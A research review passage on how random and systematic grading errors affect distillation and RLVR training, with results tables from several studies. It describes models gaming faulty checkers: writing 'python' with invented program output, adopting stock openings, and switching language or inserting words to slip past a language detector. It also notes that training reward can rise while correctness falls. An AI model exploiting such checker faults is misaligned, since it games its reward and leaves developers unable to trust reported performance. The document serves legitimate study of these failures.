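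The programming results are weak evidence about the effect of wrong answers, because most of the "wrong" programs seem to have worked. When Jiang applied the 30% corruption to the teacher's own test answers, the teacher's programming score fell by only 1.2%, which suggests that about one in 25 of the corrupted programs failed. The teacher's mathematics score fell by 23.5%, so most of the corrupted mathematics solutions were wrong, but the student still lost only 1.2 points.

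Removing the reasoning did much more damage, but this result is also in doubt because the procedure may have lost or garbled many of the answers. The teacher's own score on MATH-500 fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, although stripping the reasoning from a finished response should not change whether its answer is correct. The student may therefore have been trained on bad answers as well as on responses without reasoning.

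Jiang's experiment can't compare the effects of random and patterned errors, because it had no condition with random wrong content and its paraphrases covered every response while its wrong answers covered at most 30%. It does agree with Li and colleagues' finding that a wrong final answer does little harm to a student model. A trace with a wrong answer can still contain many valid steps. In *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), students trained on unfiltered traces even did better than students trained only on traces with correct answers.

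A consistent flaw in the reasoning can do more harm than a wrong answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared traces from a teacher that had been given the correct answer with traces from one that had not. Training on traces from the teacher given the answer lowered students' accuracy on MATH-500 by 16.2 points. Most of the harm came from traces that stated the answer early instead of working towards it. Telling the teacher to derive the answer first recovered about two-thirds of the loss.

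## Random and systematic grading errors in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model trains on its own text rather than on text a teacher model has already written, as in distillation. The model writes several answers to each problem, an automatic checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the answers marked right more likely. Some checkers compare the final answer with an answer key, some run a program against tests, and some are language models. Developers use RLVR to improve reasoning, especially in mathematics and programming.

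In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model's later answers depend on which earlier ones earned a reward, whereas a poisoned dataset stays the same as the model changes. If the checker wrongly accepts a certain kind of answer, the model starts to write more answers of that kind, so the checker makes more mistakes.

A false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call these errors random if the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong answer and equally likely to reject any right one, whatever the problem or wording. For example, a checker might accept a randomly chosen fifth of wrong answers. Systematic errors depend on a property of the answer other than its correctness, such as its format or a particular word, and are the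 counterpart of patterned poisoning. As the model's answers change during training, the rates of systematic errors can rise or fall, while those of random errors stay constant.

### How random errors shrink the signal

A common training method called GRPO compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

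The reward is 1 for an answer the checker marks right and 0 for one it marks wrong. If the checker accepts two of eight answers, each of those two has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the other six has an advantage of −0.58. Training raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers that of the rest. If all eight get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

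Let a be the false positive rate and b the false negative rate. With random errors, a right answer earns an average reward of 1 − b and a wrong one earns a. The difference between them is the signal the model can learn from:

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

If a grader gives 1 to answers it marks right and 0 to answers it marks wrong, perfect marking makes the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers 1. If the grader marks wrong answers right at a rate of a = 0.2 and right answers wrong at a rate of b = 0.1, right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so the difference shrinks to 0.7. If both rates equal p, the difference is 1 − 2p, as with symmetric flips.

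Even with a factor of 0.7, most rewarded answers can be wrong. Suppose that 10 of 100 answers to a hard problem are right, and the checker accepts 9 of those and 18 of the 90 wrong ones. Two-thirds of the rewarded answers are then wrong. Training still favours right answers, because each one is 4.5 times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one.

When the two rates add up to 1, the factor is zero. For example, a checker that accepts 70% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones gives no information about which are which. When the factor is negative, wrong answers receive more reward than right ones, and training makes the model worse.

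Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested these predictions by training a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs. It solved about 12.8% of the test problems at the start. These are the averages of five runs after 1,410 training steps:

| False positive rate | False negative rate | Factor | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
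| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The two rows with a factor of 0.3 differ, probably because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. At the starting accuracy, a checker that rejects 70% of right answers accepts only 4% of all answers, and the standard deviation is 0.19. A checker that accepts 70% of wrong answers accepts 74% of all answers, and the standard deviation is 0.44. Dividing 0.3 by these standard deviations gives a signal of 1.56 in the first case and 0.68 in the second, if groups are large and all problems are equally hard. The order might reverse in longer runs, because in Rad and colleagues' formula for late training, the remaining errors shrink faster when there are no false negatives.

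The theory also predicts that any factor above zero eventually leads to the same accuracy as perfect grading, so random errors would only slow training. The runs were too short to confirm this.

### How much random error models tolerate

Some models have learned well from very unreliable rewards. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of questions in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, which cuts the average reward difference between right and wrong answers to 0.2 of its original value. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in mathematics still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when the rewards had no errors.

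Other results are much worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments when only 30% of rewards were reversed. At that rate the factor is 0.4, so the theory predicts slower learning but no collapse.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, used a false positive rate of 0.3 and a false negative rate of 0.4. After training with these errors, Qwen3-4B scored 24.9% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 52.2% after training without them. Llama-3.2-3B scored almost the same in both cases, 52.6% with errors and 52.8% without. Gupta and Joshi suspect that the training setup caused part of the larger losses in this study. The setup lacked clipping, a common limit on how far one update can move the model, and restoring it in a short test raised the score under noise by about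 six points.

El Mansouri and colleagues also proved that random errors can lower final accuracy however long training lasts. Many developers penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, and the model settles where the effect of the rewards balances this penalty. Random errors weaken the effect of the rewards, so the model settles at a lower accuracy. Rad and colleagues' prediction of full recovery assumes no such penalty.

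### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic grading errors on a task that a computer can mark perfectly: sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps each. At each step, the model gave four answers to each of 64 new problems. The researchers built one fault at a time into an otherwise perfect checker, then tested the trained models on 500 new problems with perfect marking.

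| Checker used in training | Qwen, answers correct | OLMo, answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
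| Rejects right answers without a displayed formula | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues classify the random errors and the systematic false negatives as delays, because the models learned more slowly but ended near the accuracy reached with perfect marking. That description fits Qwen well but OLMo less well, since rejecting half of OLMo's right answers at random lowered its final accuracy by 13.5 points.

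Systematic false positives did much more damage. When the checker accepted approximate answers or "Certainly", accuracy rose and then stopped improving. With approximate answers, the checker's false positive rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned a reward, so the advantages were zero and learning stopped.

The plateaus may reflect less learning than they appear to in the table. Before training, Qwen already got 53.3% right when the researchers made its word choice less random, so its 64.3% with "Certainly" is a fairly small improvement.

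Both models collapsed when the grader accepted "python". They wrote something like a Python program followed by an invented output, rather than just adding the word to their usual working. When the grader accepted "Certainly", Qwen put the word at the start and then mostly did the sum correctly.

The main results were similar across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. But they all come from one arithmetic task with artificial faults, and faults in real checkers may interact.

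### Why some triggers spread

To find out what makes a trigger harmful, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo 51 more times, each time with a checker that accepted any answer containing a certain three-token phrase. For each phrase, they measured how often the original model used it and the average advantage that answers containing it would have had under perfect marking. They call the second measure the conditional advantage. It is negative if answers containing the phrase are worse than average.

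| Phrase | Answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases accompanied almost equally bad answers, but only the more common one caused a collapse, in which the model repeated its instructions without solving anything. One likely reason is that a rare phrase accompanying bad answers may not spread before the model learns the arithmetic. At the start, an answer with the phrase always earns a reward, while other answers earn one only about a sixth of the time. Once the model gets 90% of sums right, the phrase adds little to its reward.

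A trigger that works only some of the time is less dangerous for a similar reason. An invented output earns as much reward as a correct sum if the checker accepts every "python" answer, but only half as much on average if the checker accepts wrong ones half the time. At a rate of 50%, the models did not exploit the fault, and training was only slightly slower than normal. At 80%, Qwen began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps.

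The same faulty checker can be harmless to a different model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the checker never rewarded it for using the word.

Models can more easily work around false negatives without losing accuracy. In one experiment, the checker rejected every answer in English, which at first meant almost every answer. Qwen switched to Chinese and went on learning arithmetic, while OLMo inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models learned, but late. However, a model can't work around a checker that rejects every answer in some subject, because the checker then provides no signal in that subject.

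### Why an error rate measured beforehand can mislead

Halving a checker's errors can make training go worse. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted approximate answers and made it accept them only when they were too high, or only when they were too low. This removed some false positives, but the models ended with lower accuracy, especially OLMo. The one-sided fault probably taught the models to overestimate or underestimate, while the two-sided fault did not push them in either direction.

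The reward during training doesn't reveal the problem either. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out when reward can rise while correctness falls. They showed that what a developer observes during RLVR is generally not enough to detect wrong answers that the checker accepts. They propose adding audits, which are separate checks of whether answers are correct.

Occasionally using a perfect checker also helped in the arithmetic experiments. With one on every tenth step, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required a perfect checker on every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger but combined it with correct working, which satisfied both checkers.

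Gupta and Joshi report similar failures with checkers that nobody had deliberately broken. One language-model judge tended to accept answers with stock openings, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. But not every systematic false positive is exploitable. In one study, incomplete tests for Python programs inflated the training reward by about 8 points, while accuracy on new problems changed by only 0.2. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can find and repeat an error matters more than how often it occurs. They warn that the evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

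### When random errors do more harm

The way random errors fall on a group also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write Python programs and reversed 10% of the test results in two ways. In some runs they reversed whole groups of answers to a problem, and in others they reversed individual answers. The scores are the best average share of tests passed:

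| Model | No errors | Whole groups reversed | Individual answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.864 |
| GLM4 9B | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.866 |

With eight answers per group, reversing all the grades in 10% of groups leaves 90% of groups untouched, while reversing 10% of grades individually leaves only 43% untouched (0.9 to the eighth power is 0.43). If all eight answers are right, reversing the whole group's grades gives every answer a reward of zero, which does no harm. Reversing just one grade gives that answer an advantage of −2.65, so training pushes the model away from a correct solution. This comparison is tentative because Plesner and colleagues did only one or two runs per model with individual reversals.

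Random errors did more harm than systematic ones in one experiment, as in the student data. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with answer keys that were entirely wrong. Keys containing the model's own earlier mistakes left accuracy 8.5 to 10 points lower than training with correct keys did. Keys containing random answers left it 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than before training.

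The signal factor doesn't explain this order. With a wrong key, the checker rejects every right answer, so the false negative rate is 100% and the factor can't be above zero. The model repeats its own mistakes far more often than it produces a random number, so the factor is lower for keys containing those mistakes, and by that measure they should have done more harm.

Random errors may have done less harm because the rewarded answers still contained sensible working in the required format. Learning that working can help a model solve other problems, whereas learning a particular wrong answer rarely affects them. An answer matches a random key only by chance, and GRPO gives such a match a lot of weight. If only one of 16 answers earns a reward, its advantage is 3.87, however bad its reasoning.

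Zhu and Kang argue that randomly reversed rewards are a poor model of real grading errors, because most rule-based checkers always give the same answer the same mark. A wrong answer key misleads the model every time the problem comes up, while errors drawn at random each time tend to cancel out. Gupta and Joshi consider Lv and colleagues' optimistic results compatible with Zhu and Kang's pessimistic ones because the two concern different kinds of error. Methods that correct for random reversals also failed in Zhu and Kang's experiments, even when given the true error rate.

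### Why the order differs from the student data

Random errors did the most harm in the student experiment, but in the arithmetic experiments their effects were mostly mild, while some systematic errors were ruinous. Much of the difference comes from whether the model can make the errors more frequent. Liu and colleagues fixed the number of false sequences in advance, and a knowledge-tracing model gains nothing by producing more of them. In RLVR, the model itself writes the pattern that triggers the grading error, so a fault that affects a small share of answers at the start can affect nearly all of them 50 steps later.

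The location of the trigger also affects the test results. A backdoor trigger is part of the input, and ordinary test questions don't contain it. The word "python" was part of the output, so the faulty behavior the model had learned carried over to every test question.

Random errors also corrupted less of the training data in RLVR. A grading error changes the reward but not the problem the model reads, whereas a flipped answer also corrupts the student's history.

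The amounts of error also differed. If Liu and colleagues flipped half of all answers in both directions, their highest ratio corresponds to a signal factor of zero, at which RLVR also hardly improves a model. In the arithmetic experiments, the most severe random errors affected 50% of right answers or 50% of wrong ones, but not both, which left a signal factor of 0.5.
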